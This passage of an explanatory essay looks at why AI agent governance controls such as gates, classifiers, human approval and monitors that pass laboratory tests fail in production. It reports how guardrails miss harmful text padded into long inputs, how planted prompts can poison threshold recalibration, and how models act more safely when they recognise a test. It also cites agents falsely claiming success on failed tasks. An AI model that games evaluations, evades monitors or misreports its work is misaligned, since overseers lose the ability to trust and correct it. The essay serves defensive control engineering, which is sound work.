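# Why governance controls that pass laboratory tests can fail in production, and what staged deployment adds

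## What is a governance control, and what does a laboratory pass show?

A governance control is a mechanism that permits, blocks, escalates, records or stops an AI system's actions according to a stated rule. Most recent work on such controls concerns AI agents, which are programs in which a language model decides on the next step and takes it through a tool, such as a database query, an email, a payment or the movement of a robot arm. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) that the same agent can take different routes through the same task on different runs, so its developers have no single behaviour to verify in advance. Developers instead put controls between the model and its tools, and test those controls. The tester chooses the inputs, configuration and faults in a laboratory test, but nobody chooses them in production, where the system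 operates with real users, data, load and consequences.

A control is narrower than the objective behind it. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) treats "accountability" and "least privilege" as objectives, which often come from published standards and which no computer can execute. To turn an objective into a control, Koch specifies who acts, the kind of action, the resource it touches, the precondition, what the control decides, what evidence it leaves and who answers for it. The rule that purchases above €5,000 need human approval converts well, because it is precise and the amount is visible before the purchase. "Supplier ranking should remain fair" does not, and Koch leaves it mainly to design, audit and human review. Testing also requires a definite rule, because without one a tester has no right answer against which to score the control.

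### The main kinds of control

Rule-based gates apply fixed conditions, such as allowing an account to read but not write, or blocking a particular tool. They enforce the conditions they cover but handle context poorly. For example, an agent with permission to read a database and send email can leak the database, and Kaptein and colleagues observe that ordinary access control cannot distinguish harmful uses of that combination from harmless ones.

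A model-based classifier or judge is a second AI model that reads a proposed action and decides whether it should go ahead. It can handle cases that no rule-writer foresaw, but it is sometimes wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a commercial example in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Harmless tools and edits inside the project folder run without a check, and a classifier judges everything else. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

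Human approval leaves the decision to a person. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an interruption that suspends the agent until a higher authority, human or otherwise, responds. People can weigh circumstances that no rule mentions, but they also get tired. Kaptein and colleagues doubt that a reviewer who faces a large amount of context under time pressure does more than approve requests without real scrutiny.

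Monitors watch and record an agent's actions without blocking them. Stop mechanisms halt an agent that is already running, and rollback mechanisms return a system to an earlier version or state. Real designs combine all of these. The controller in *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) has seven possible responses: allow, monitor, require evidence, escalate, pause, deny and roll back. The choice depends partly on whether the action can be reversed, so a doubt that triggers only monitoring for a reversible action can require escalation for an irreversible one. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) assigns much the same functions to a governance layer for robots, whose actions are harder to reverse because a collision with a person cannot be undone.

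### An invented example: the database gate

This example and its numbers are invented, and later sections return to it. A company lets an agent maintain its customer database. Every command the agent writes passes through a gate before the database runs it. Commands that only read data run immediately. Commands that would delete a whole table go straight to a human reviewer. All other commands go to a judge, a separate language model that compares the command with what the employee asked for and returns a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.7 or higher, the command waits for the reviewer; otherwise, it runs. Anthropic's log of its own agents' misbehaviour includes a similar real case, in which an agent attempted to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database.

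Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands a day and 20 of them should not run. The base rate, the share of all actions that the control should stop, is then 0.2%. If the gate and judge let 2 of those 20 through, the miss rate is 10%. If they hold 100 of the 9,980 acceptable commands, the false-alarm rate is about 1%. Even with these respectable rates, the reviewer receives 118 commands a day of which only 18 are bad, because bad commands are so rare. Any of those 18 that the reviewer approves also counts as a miss for the whole arrangement.

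The 0.7 is the threshold, the score at which the judge acts. Lower it to 0.4 and the judge will catch more bad commands and hold up more good ones. Anthropic published figures for a trade of this kind. Its classifier starts with a fast filter under instructions to err towards blocking, which missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions collected from real sessions and blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. A slower step then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. With that step in place false alarms fell to 0.4%, and misses rose to 17%. (17% of 52 is about nine actions. A sample that small is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.)

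In its glossary for a 2025 pilot evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counts a guardrail as violated both when an application releases prohibited content and when it withholds permitted content.

Thresholds and rates describe a control that is working. If the judge crashes or takes too long to answer, the gate must still do something with the command. A gate that fails open runs the command, while one that fails closed holds it. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses includes failing open, which it attributes to a wish to keep the product functioning and support costs low. But if the gate fails closed, every outage of the judge stops the agent's work, and Koch expects people to bypass safety measures that destroy usability. The system also needs a rule for when the reviewer is unavailable. Claude Code, for example, turns to the user after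 three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and terminates if it is running with no user to ask.

### What a pass licenses

Suppose the company tests its approval gate as *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes. An automated script first checks that the agent halts before its command has any effect and leaves a valid record of the pending decision. The script then simulates an approval and a rejection to check that the agent obeys both. The test is worth running because a gate that fails it doesn't work. But the result would be the same whether the reviewer was careful or approved everything, because the script supplies the decisions.

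Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial that shows how much that omission can hide. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which proves little by itself because most commands are harmless. So the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for its classifier and against manual prompts, and the testers worked in a purpose-built environment with none of their own code at risk, so the refusal rate may well be higher among engineers guarding their own systems. It would have to be much higher for human approval to be as reliable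 a safeguard as the scripted test suggests.

A pass shows that this version of the control, in this configuration, made few errors on these inputs and with these faults. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) formalizes this. A test shows that a system U has a property P over the scenarios executed, inside an apparatus S, under a set of assumptions Λ. One can infer a claim D about deployment only as far as Λ justifies it. For the database gate, P might be "the judge missed no more than 10% of 500 planted commands", and D might be "the gate will protect the customer database". To get from P to D, Λ must include the assumptions that the planted commands resemble the agent's real ones, that the test database responds at the same speed as the live one, and that the logs capture every command.

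Singh and colleagues add a weakest-link rule, under which a deployment claim can be no stronger than its weakest necessary piece of evidence. So if nobody has measured how the gate behaves when the judge responds slowly, testing another thousand planted commands will make the estimate of the miss rate more precise but won't strengthen the deployment claim.

Some developers state these limits when they report their results. Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases through their controller, which identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. They say this illustrates how the controller behaves under the policies and event orders they specified, not how effective it is in production. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) proposes a numerical readiness score for agents, which is built into a tool from his own company. He says a high score holds for the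 tested scope and evidence and does not guarantee that the agent will never fail.

Every measurement is conditional, and engineers can rely on one when they have reason to think the conditions carry over. For AI systems, the general record is discouraging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) contains a milder version of the same warning. Tests can also overstate risk. In NIST's 2025 pilot, annotators scored the risk of three chatbot applications from 0 to 10, with higher scores worse. A travel planner scored 0.72 on a handful of preset prompts and 3.06 when people used it in realistic settings, while a meal planner's score fell from 6.30 to 3.56. These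 are single applications in a small pilot, so they can't establish the usual size of the gap, but they do show that adding a fixed safety margin would not correct for it.

### Four steps from the pass to production

To conclude from a laboratory pass that a control will work in production, we have to assume that four things stay the same. Any of these assumptions can be wrong.

1. The inputs are the same. Employees will ask the agent for things that no tester thought of, and the judge's error rates move with the mix. The agent may contribute to the difference as well: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real deployment, so the commands an agent writes in the laboratory may be unusually well behaved.

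2. The surroundings are the same. A nightly script with its own database password never passes through the gate at all. Bhadane and colleagues call this a governance bypass and place it outside anything their design can prevent. Facts can also shift between check and action. In their illustration, an insurance agent approves a claim for $4,800 under a rule that sends claims of $5,000 or more to a senior reviewer, and before the payment goes out a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. In the database example, the reviewer might approve a deletion at noon when it matches 40 rows, and the database might run it at three o'clock when it matches 4,000.

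3. The version is the same over time. Teams update the agent's model, the judge's instructions and the gate's rules, and the test result belongs to whatever was running on the day. Even an improvement can open holes. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the Claude Code classifier, Anthropic strengthened it and Apollo tried again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed. It also missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

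4. The faults come in the same combinations. Suppose the testers took the judge offline in one test and the reviewer away in another, and the gate coped both times. They have learned nothing about an afternoon when both are missing, and separate failures of this sort do coincide in service.

All four have to hold. A control with an excellent record on the first three can still fail on the last, and more tests of the kind it has already passed will not reveal the failure.

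### The stages between laboratory and full use

Staged deployment replaces these assumptions with observation, a few at a time. The stages run in this order:

- Laboratory and simulation: testers choose everything, and simulation adds feedback, so that an action changes what the system meets next.
- Hardware-in-the-loop: real devices run against a simulated environment in real time, which makes timing, interfaces and device faults real.
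- Shadow deployment: the control receives live inputs and records its decisions without acting on them, which makes the inputs real.
- Limited production: the control acts on a small, bounded share of real operation, which makes the consequences real, including how people respond to them.
- Full production: the control acts on everything, which makes the full load, the whole range of users and the rare combinations of faults real.

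Hardware-in-the-loop testing was developed for physical devices and has no exact equivalent for a purely digital control. For the database gate, the closest equivalent would be to run the actual gate software and a real database server under artificial traffic, which Singh and colleagues would call software-in-the-loop testing. Their sequence for physical systems goes from hardware-in-the-loop testing to a supervised field trial, in which the system operates in real conditions with restricted authority.

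More realistic tests carry more risk. A delayed message that corrupts a simulated robot's state can reach a powered motor once real hardware is attached, and a field trial exposes people to direct harm. Singh and colleagues therefore want each hand-off between stages to specify the assumption now being tested and the safeguards that limit the damage if it is false. They also argue that later stages do not make earlier ones redundant. Engineers cannot use a field trial to reconstruct a software timing fault that nobody logged, or use repeatable simulations, however many they run, to establish how fast a physical relay opens.

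## How do real inputs change a control's error rates?

The most basic difference between a test set and production is the base rate, the share of actions that are harmful. Consider a gate that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones. Testers need many harmful cases to measure its misses, so half the test set might be harmful. On that set, 99% of the gate's alarms would be correct. In production, perhaps one action in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million actions, the gate would then catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 acceptable ones. Only about 1% of its alarms would be correct, even though it misses harmful actions and flags acceptable ones at the same rates as in the laboratory.

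| Share of actions that are harmful | True alarms per million actions | False alarms per million actions | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.2% | 1,980 | 9,980 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

In general, if p is the base rate, c the share of harmful actions that the gate catches and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

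pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

When harmful actions are rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, f. Suppose 100 of every million actions are harmful, and a gate catches 99 of them with an f of 1%. Catching the last one would add only one correct alarm. To make half of the alarms correct, the developers would have to cut f to about 0.01%, and a laboratory test of ordinary size can't show that f is that low. If a gate raises no false alarms on 1,000 acceptable test cases, f could still be as high as 0.3% (the 95% upper bound), so a gate that passes this test could still send reviewers 3,000 false alarms per million actions. Ruling out an f above 0.01% takes about 30,000 acceptable cases without a false alarm.

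### Three kinds of shift

That calculation assumed that the gate's two error rates carry over from the laboratory. Whether they do depends on what has changed. Write X for an action together with its context, and Y for the correct verdict on it, stop or allow. There are three kinds of distribution shift to separate:

- Label shift changes the share of harmful cases, P(Y), and leaves each class looking as it did. Suppose someone attacks the company's database agent with the same tricks that the testers used. Harmful commands go from 20 a day to 200, and the gate and judge still miss one in ten.
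- Covariate shift changes the kinds of input, P(X), while the correct verdict on any given input stays the same. For example, a new team starts to use the agent for long migration scripts, which the testers hardly covered.
- Conditional shift changes the link between input and verdict, P(Y|X). The company decides to keep all customer records for seven years, so a deletion that was fine last month is now wrong. The commands themselves look the same as ever.

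Covariate shift changes error rates because an overall miss rate is a weighted average over kinds of input. Suppose the judge misses 5% of harmful short commands and 50% of harmful long scripts. If scripts make up a tenth of the harmful test cases, the testers measure a miss rate of 9.5%. If scripts make up six tenths of the harmful commands in production, the miss rate there is 32%, even though the judge's miss rate for each kind is unchanged.

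Developers can correct for some shifts by reweighting the labelled examples they already have. If a class makes up 6.25% of those examples but now accounts for 30% of traffic, each example in that class gets a weight of 4.8 when developers reset the threshold. Other shifts require people to label new cases.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, compared the two repairs. Their gate passes an answer only when it looks reliable enough and otherwise abstains. They measured precision (the share of passed answers that are right) and coverage (the share of traffic that the gate passes), with a default precision target of 90%. The task was to sort users' requests by intent, and some requests fell outside every intent the system knew. When the share of these out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the unrepaired gate's precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the true new share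 raised precision to 93.5% but left coverage at only 45.5%. In practice developers have to estimate the new share. Reweighting with an estimate gave 86.7% precision, below the target, and 68.7% coverage.

The experiment created a conditional shift by turning a fraction of the confident correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. Reweighting can't correct for this kind of shift because it computes weights from differences between old and new inputs, and here the inputs are the same. Fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% when the fraction was 5%, with coverage at 51.7%. When the fraction was 10%, no run could certify any traffic, so the gate abstained on everything. A monitor with labels for 5% of the traffic was also slow to notice the change, detecting a 2.5% conditional shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

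Certifying a control again also takes more fresh labels as its error rate approaches the allowed limit. Suppose a company wants to certify 90% precision separately for each of fifty tools. Priye and colleagues calculate that, for an 80% chance of success, each tool needs 450 labelled examples if the true error rate is 5% and 13,407 if it is 9%. A shift in inputs that pushes the error rate towards the 10% limit can therefore increase the number of labels needed about thirtyfold.

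The precision and coverage figures under shift may not carry over to judging an agent's commands, because they come from sorting requests, a much tidier task. When the same researchers certified an agent's tool calls, without any shift, a 90% target left only 17% of the calls covered. The conclusions about what reweighting can and can't repair do carry over, because they follow from the definitions.

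A developer can in principle correct for covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs, by weighting each old example by how much more common its kind has become. This doesn't work if the old set has no examples of the new kind. The method can also fail without any error message. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, estimated the weights with a simple model trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. For three of four safety classifiers, the model separated the two sets perfectly, so every old example got the same minimum weight and the reweighting changed little.

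### Long inputs

Almost any working agent will produce a covariate shift in input length, because files, tool outputs and earlier steps accumulate in its context. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, embedded short test texts in harmless Wikipedia passages and tested 15 guardrail models as the total length grew from about 250 words to about 32,000. The share of harmful texts that the guardrails caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, but the drop varied widely. WildGuard fell from 86% to 0.1% and Llama Guard 3 from 66% to 14.5%, while gpt-oss-safeguard fell only from 84% to 69%. The average share of harmless texts that the guardrails passed barely changed, so a team that monitored only false alarms would probably have missed the problem.

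To test whether length itself caused the drop, the researchers filled the same space with copies of the harmful text. The catch rate fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% with harmless filler. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution, as the harmful passage becomes a smaller part of what the guardrail reads. All of these inputs are synthetic, but when Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six guardrails with real chats, program code and Chinese text as filler, the catch rate still fell by 33 to 41 points, so the effect isn't specific to English Wikipedia.

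One fix is to split the input into pieces and flag the whole input if the guardrail flags any piece. With a piece size that depended on the input's length, this raised the average F1 score of six guardrails, a combined measure of misses and false alarms, from 65 to 82 out of 100. But splitting also gives the guardrail more chances to raise a false alarm. An input of 32,768 words makes 64 pieces of 512 words, and if each piece had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the guardrail would flag 47% of harmless inputs of that length. Errors on neighbouring pieces are probably not independent, so the real figure should be lower, but the false-alarm rate per piece is still a poor guide to the rate for whole inputs.

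A limit on the judge's own output can do similar damage. Reasoning models write hidden reasoning before they answer, so a tight cap can cut them off before they give an answer. In Leong's tests, the software assigned these empty responses a default score. OpenAI's o3 needed a cap of 46 tokens (word fragments) to return a valid score on half of the simple harmless prompts, and 117 tokens on half of the harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix. A tester who chose an 80-token cap because it worked on most harmless prompts would have a judge that failed on most of these attacks. Leong measured these thresholds on one model with one scoring prompt, so the numbers will differ elsewhere.

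### Thresholds that drift while the ranking holds

The usual measure of a detector's scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If every score, harmful or harmless, then rises by 1, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the same threshold now flags 9% of harmless prompts.

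An update to the governed model can move the scores in this way even if users keep sending the same prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this on probes, which are small linear classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag suspicious prompts. They trained each probe on the old version of a model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze the probe and threshold, and swapped in the new version. The experiment covered 16 public updates in 18 combinations of update and dataset. They counted a combination as damaged if the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

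Eleven of the 18 met that rule, 8 of 9 in the first phase of the study and 3 of 9 in the second. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while the AUROC fell by 0.0058. All 18 passed an existing test for stale probes, which uses only the AUROC.

In ten of the eleven damaged combinations, the probe became stricter and also caught more harmful prompts. The exception was the update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2, after which the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Missing harmful prompts is more dangerous than being too strict, because users complain about a guardrail that blocks too much but may never notice one that blocks too little.

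The figure of 8 in 9 probably overstates the risk for an ordinary company. Six of the seven updates in the first phase turned a raw base model into a chat model, which few companies would do while a guardrail depended on that model. The second phase included four updates from one released chat model to its successor, a more realistic case. Two of those four met the damage rule, one of them narrowly. Four cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they are enough reason to measure the false-alarm rate again after every update. The 0.7 threshold in the database example may have the same problem whenever a provider updates the model behind the judge, although Shire and Kim tested probes, not judges of that kind.

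The repair takes little work and no new labels. The operator runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and resets the threshold so that it flags 1% of them. In the nine first-phase combinations, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. However, it also gives attackers a reason to tamper with the stored set. With 1,000 stored prompts, the new threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores can raise it above the score of every harmless prompt. When Shire and Kim did this, the probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

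### Detecting a shift while the control runs

Correct labels usually arrive late in production, if they arrive at all, so a monitor has to work mostly from the control's scores. Leong's monitor compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference sample. It computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|.

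The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a level that it rarely reaches on unshifted traffic.

Leong tested four safety classifiers on five kinds of input shift, with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 runs. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The monitor raised an alarm in every run, but Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift produced no alarm. By that standard, the monitor detected the shift in 86.8% of runs. The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window. False-alarm rates on the unshifted streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

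Those false-alarm rates are for each stream of 500 prompts. The database agent issues 10,000 commands a day, which is twenty such streams, so at the same rates its operators would get between about three false alarms a week and two a day.

The shifts were also easy to detect, because traffic changed abruptly from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. Leong says the benchmark measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of lost accuracy. In a simulation that mixed shifted scores into ordinary traffic, the monitor needed them to make up 20% of the stream before it caught the shift 80% of the time. CUSUM, an older method that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4%, after about 930 prompts. Neither method is very sensitive relative to the base rate at the start of this section. Harmful actions could rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and still be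 below the smallest share at which either method reached 80% detection.

Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can also raise error rates. When Leong tested one classifier's monitor on a mixture of chat, code, creative writing and other harmless prompts, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The monitor therefore has the same weakness as the control it monitors, and operators need a sample of real traffic before they can calibrate it properly.

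Some failures can't be detected from a classifier's scores. Leong streamed 22 adversarial prompts that had fooled one classifier to that classifier's own monitor, which missed them in 38 of 40 runs because most of the prompts scored as low as harmless ones. A conditional shift doesn't change the scores at all, since the inputs stay the same and only the right answers change, so detecting it requires fresh labels.

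### When the governed model recognizes the test

The agent can add to the shift by behaving better when it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models often recognize evaluations, but the results were sensitive to how recognition was measured. Changing the model that generated the deployment transcripts used for comparison could change which models ranked as most aware, and prompts that drew out recognition well in one model did little better than chance in others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe on the internal activations of each of six models could separate test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. It also mentions that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often on being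 tested that the evaluator thought the results were unreliable.

Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes how a model behaves. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in September 2025, using evaluations for covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), which summarises the work, models can take fewer covert actions when they reason explicitly about being in a test, and more when researchers remove that reasoning. Because the researchers intervened on the reasoning, this is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be. The effect is worrying because it makes models look safer in tests than they would be if they did not recognise them.

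Other measurements have found a much smaller effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) looked for a compliance gap, a difference in how readily a model complies depending on whether it believes it is being observed, and found a gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that awareness that a model puts into words has limited effect on its behaviour. These results can all be true if the effect is real for some models and behaviours and negligible for the rest, which seems the most likely reading at the moment.

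None of these results gives a rate for production. The Apollo and OpenAI experiment compared two laboratory conditions. Even after the researchers removed a model's reasoning about being tested, it was still working on invented tasks, and its reasoning had been altered, so its rate of covert actions isn't an estimate of what it would do for real users. A model that can sort transcripts into tests and real use when asked also may not do so unprompted in the middle of a job.

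An agent may behave better in tests than in production, and how much this matters for a control depends on where the testers got their harmful cases. If they let the agent run freely and count what the control catches, such an agent produces few harmful commands, and the testers underestimate the base rate. If they plant harmful commands themselves, they can have as many as they want, but only of the kinds they thought of. An agent that is hiding something may write other kinds. That would be another covariate shift, which testers can't measure until they have commands from real operation.

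## How can a correct control fail because of what surrounds it?

Miss rates and false-alarm rates describe only the actions that reach a control. In production, other software has to call the control, give it current data and the right settings, and carry out its verdict. Even if the judge in the database example scored every command perfectly when tested alone in the laboratory, it could still fail to protect the database. The agent might have a second route to the database. The judge might use last month's permissions, or run with a threshold of 7 because someone dropped a decimal point. Or it might correctly return "hold" to a gate that logs the verdict and runs the command anyway.

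*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files and found a guardrail failure in 147 of them. In 77, a policy covered the agent's built-in file tools, but the agent reached the files by a second route, the command shell, where the policy did not apply. Such a policy can be correct as written and pass all its own tests. The counts don't show how often guardrails fail, because people seldom report one that worked.

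### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

Wrong data, wrong settings and ignored verdicts all appear in the records of a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner by messaging app. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, analyses 22 incidents from April to June 2026. In each one, the system was failing while its automated indicators showed no problem. Wu sorted them by how the error escaped notice:

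| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The production machine behaves differently from the development machine | 1 | A text-processing tool aborted on malformed characters and took a monitoring script down with it |
| The code assumes something false about production | 4 | A component looked for a file in three places, none of them correct |
| A layer of software swallows the error or strips out its cause | 5 | An exhausted usage quota reached the owner as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
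| A model or script turns an error into plausible false content | 4 | A model read cached error messages and reported a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face |
| Someone skips an operational step, or a diagnostic tool can't see | 8 | A finished, tested job never ran because nobody added it to the schedule |

The component that couldn't find its file fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. It logged this, but nobody read the log. Its unit tests (automatic tests of small pieces of code) kept passing because the developers had laid out the test files according to the same wrong assumption. The monitoring script stayed down for seven days because nothing monitored it.

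Some of the failures were in the governance checks themselves. A daily audit counted the checks that returned "fail", but a check that crashed returned "error", so the audit could report that every rule held even when some checks had crashed. In another case, the program that ran the checks read their code from one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For each of these, the program ran an empty string, which raises no error, and recorded a pass. This went on for months before the developers discovered it, when they deliberately broke something that a new check should have caught and the check still passed.

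By the end of the study the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, and these stayed green through most of the incidents. A person reading the output as an ordinary user discovered about 70% of the failures, often from a remark as vague as "this digest looks shallow". (Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, later automated part of that reading with an observer that had ten silent failures of its own.)

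The 70% figure should not be generalized, because it comes from one system with an unusually attentive owner, and Wu gives it as a rough share. The share for unit tests is near zero partly by definition, since an error that a test catches early never becomes a silent incident. The system's two operators assigned all the labels without an independent check, and one of them was Claude, Anthropic's model, which also drafted the paper. Failures that were still silent when the study ended are not included, so the longest silences may be missing from the recorded range of 13 hours to 60 days.

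Agent benchmarks provide some evidence that failures often come with a report of success. Advani, in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 benchmark runs by agents from eight model families. In 45–48% of the failed runs on airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success although the requested change had never happened. The share was only 3% on telecom tasks, so it depends heavily on the design of the environment. These are failures of agents, not controls, but they make it unsafe to treat an agent's claim of success as a sign that everything around it worked.

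### Are these just ordinary software bugs?

A wrong file path and a misnamed field are ordinary bugs, arguably not specific to AI governance, and engineers have tested integrations for decades. Wu concedes much of this and traces the swallowed errors and skipped steps to "gray failure", a term from cloud computing for components that degrade while their failure detectors report them healthy. The repairs are ordinary too. Wu's developers stopped the false Hugging Face story by changing a few characters to redirect diagnostic messages away from the data the model read.

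A broken control can be harder to notice than other broken software. When a payroll program breaks, employees go unpaid and complain. A control that has stopped working produces no alarms, but neither does a working control when there is nothing to stop. If a working control would act n times on average in some period, and the occasions arise independently, the chance that it stays silent for the whole period is e^(−n). The database gate holds 118 commands over an eight-hour day, or about five every twenty minutes. If it is working, twenty minutes of silence has a probability below 1%, so the operators should soon suspect a fault. A rule that blocks the deletion of whole tables might have cause to act only once a month. Even if the rule works, a month of silence has a probability of 37%, and the probability takes three months to fall to 5%.

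False alarms are therefore useful evidence that a control is still running. Of the gate's 118 daily holds, 100 are mistakes. A better judge would make fewer mistakes, so people would take longer to notice if it stopped running.

Diagnostic tools can have the same defect. The longest silent failure in Wu's study was in a backup and lasted 60 days. During several weeks of investigation, the Mac's security system was also denying access to the developers' diagnostic tools. The tools returned empty output, which the diagnosis software recorded as normal. The developers later changed the tools to record "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

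Wu's general remedy is to plant a violation, confirm that the check catches it, and then undo the violation. Because the developers know that an alarm is due, its absence is evidence that the check has failed. This works only for violations that someone has thought of. When Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents, the existing audit could not have fully prevented any of them, although checks added afterwards would block 13 if they recurred. So the objection is right about the causes and most of the repairs, but it doesn't follow that the usual monitoring will notice these failures, because it detects a problem only when an error appears.

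### When an approval outlives the facts

Timing can defeat a control even when every part is switched on and connected. Here is how it might happen at the database gate:

1. At 11:50, the agent writes a command to delete all customer records marked as duplicates. The judge scores it 0.8, so the gate holds it.
2. At noon, the reviewer looks at the database, finds 40 matching records and approves the command. The gate stores "approved" beside it.
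3. At two o'clock, a faulty import job marks another 3,960 records as duplicates. An administrator also withdraws the requesting employee's right to delete records.
4. At three o'clock, when the maintenance window opens, the gate finds the stored approval and runs the command. The database deletes 4,000 records.

The judge correctly flagged the command as doubtful, the reviewer correctly approved 40 deletions, and the gate applied the reviewer's decision. A laboratory test would probably miss the problem because testers tend to run a command seconds after approving it, on a database that nobody else is changing.

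Bhadane and colleagues propose to separate the approval from what they call an allowance. The approval is a record of what someone decided. The allowance is permission to proceed, and it lasts only as long as the facts behind the decision stay the same. For this deletion, the controller would store the count of 40 records, the employee's right to delete and the version of the deletion rule. The import job's change would go into an append-only log. Since the count is one of the stored facts, the allowance would lapse and stay lapsed even if the count later returned to 40. The gate would check the allowance just before running the command, with no chance for another change between the check and the command. It would find that the allowance had lapsed and hold the deletion.

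Databases have long used a version of this idea over short periods, called optimistic concurrency control. Before saving a transaction, the database checks that the values the transaction read have not changed. Bhadane and colleagues extend the idea to business decisions that can wait for days.

Their proof that no action runs on a stale approval needs four assumptions:

- Every consequential action passes through the controller.
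- Every relevant change reaches the log before an action that depends on it runs.
- Nobody alters the log or the stored versions of the rules.
- No change can enter between the final check and the action.

The first two are assumptions about the connections between systems, where Wu's incidents happened. If the import job doesn't write to the log, the controller will act on the stale approval and its records will show nothing wrong. Engineers must also list the right facts. If they store the employee's permission but forget the record count, an import error alone won't cancel the allowance. Listing everything, however, can cause unnecessary cancellations. In five test cases full of irrelevant events, a version that treated every change as relevant cancelled five allowances, while the selective version cancelled none.

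In the 42-case scripted replay, 23 actions should not have taken effect given the final facts. Fifteen of them did under a comparison system that never revisited an approval. One did under the proposed design, because the facts changed after that action had started. The comparison is weak. By the paper's own account, simply rechecking the policy before each action would detect many of the same changes. Two of the paper's four authors use email addresses at runctrl.ai, which suggests a commercial interest in runtime control, and the paper has no statement of interests. Readers can check the mechanism's logic, but the fall from 15 to 1 deserves little weight until someone compares the design with a stronger alternative.

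*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026), from a university group, describes a similar remedy. It ties each authorization to the live request, the policy version in force and fresh evidence, such as a current change approval. If required evidence has expired, an action that the rules would otherwise allow goes to human review. The group observed no wrongly allowed actions in 60,000 synthetic cases, but such cases can't show whether a real company's systems would deliver fresh evidence on time.

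### Reviewers under load

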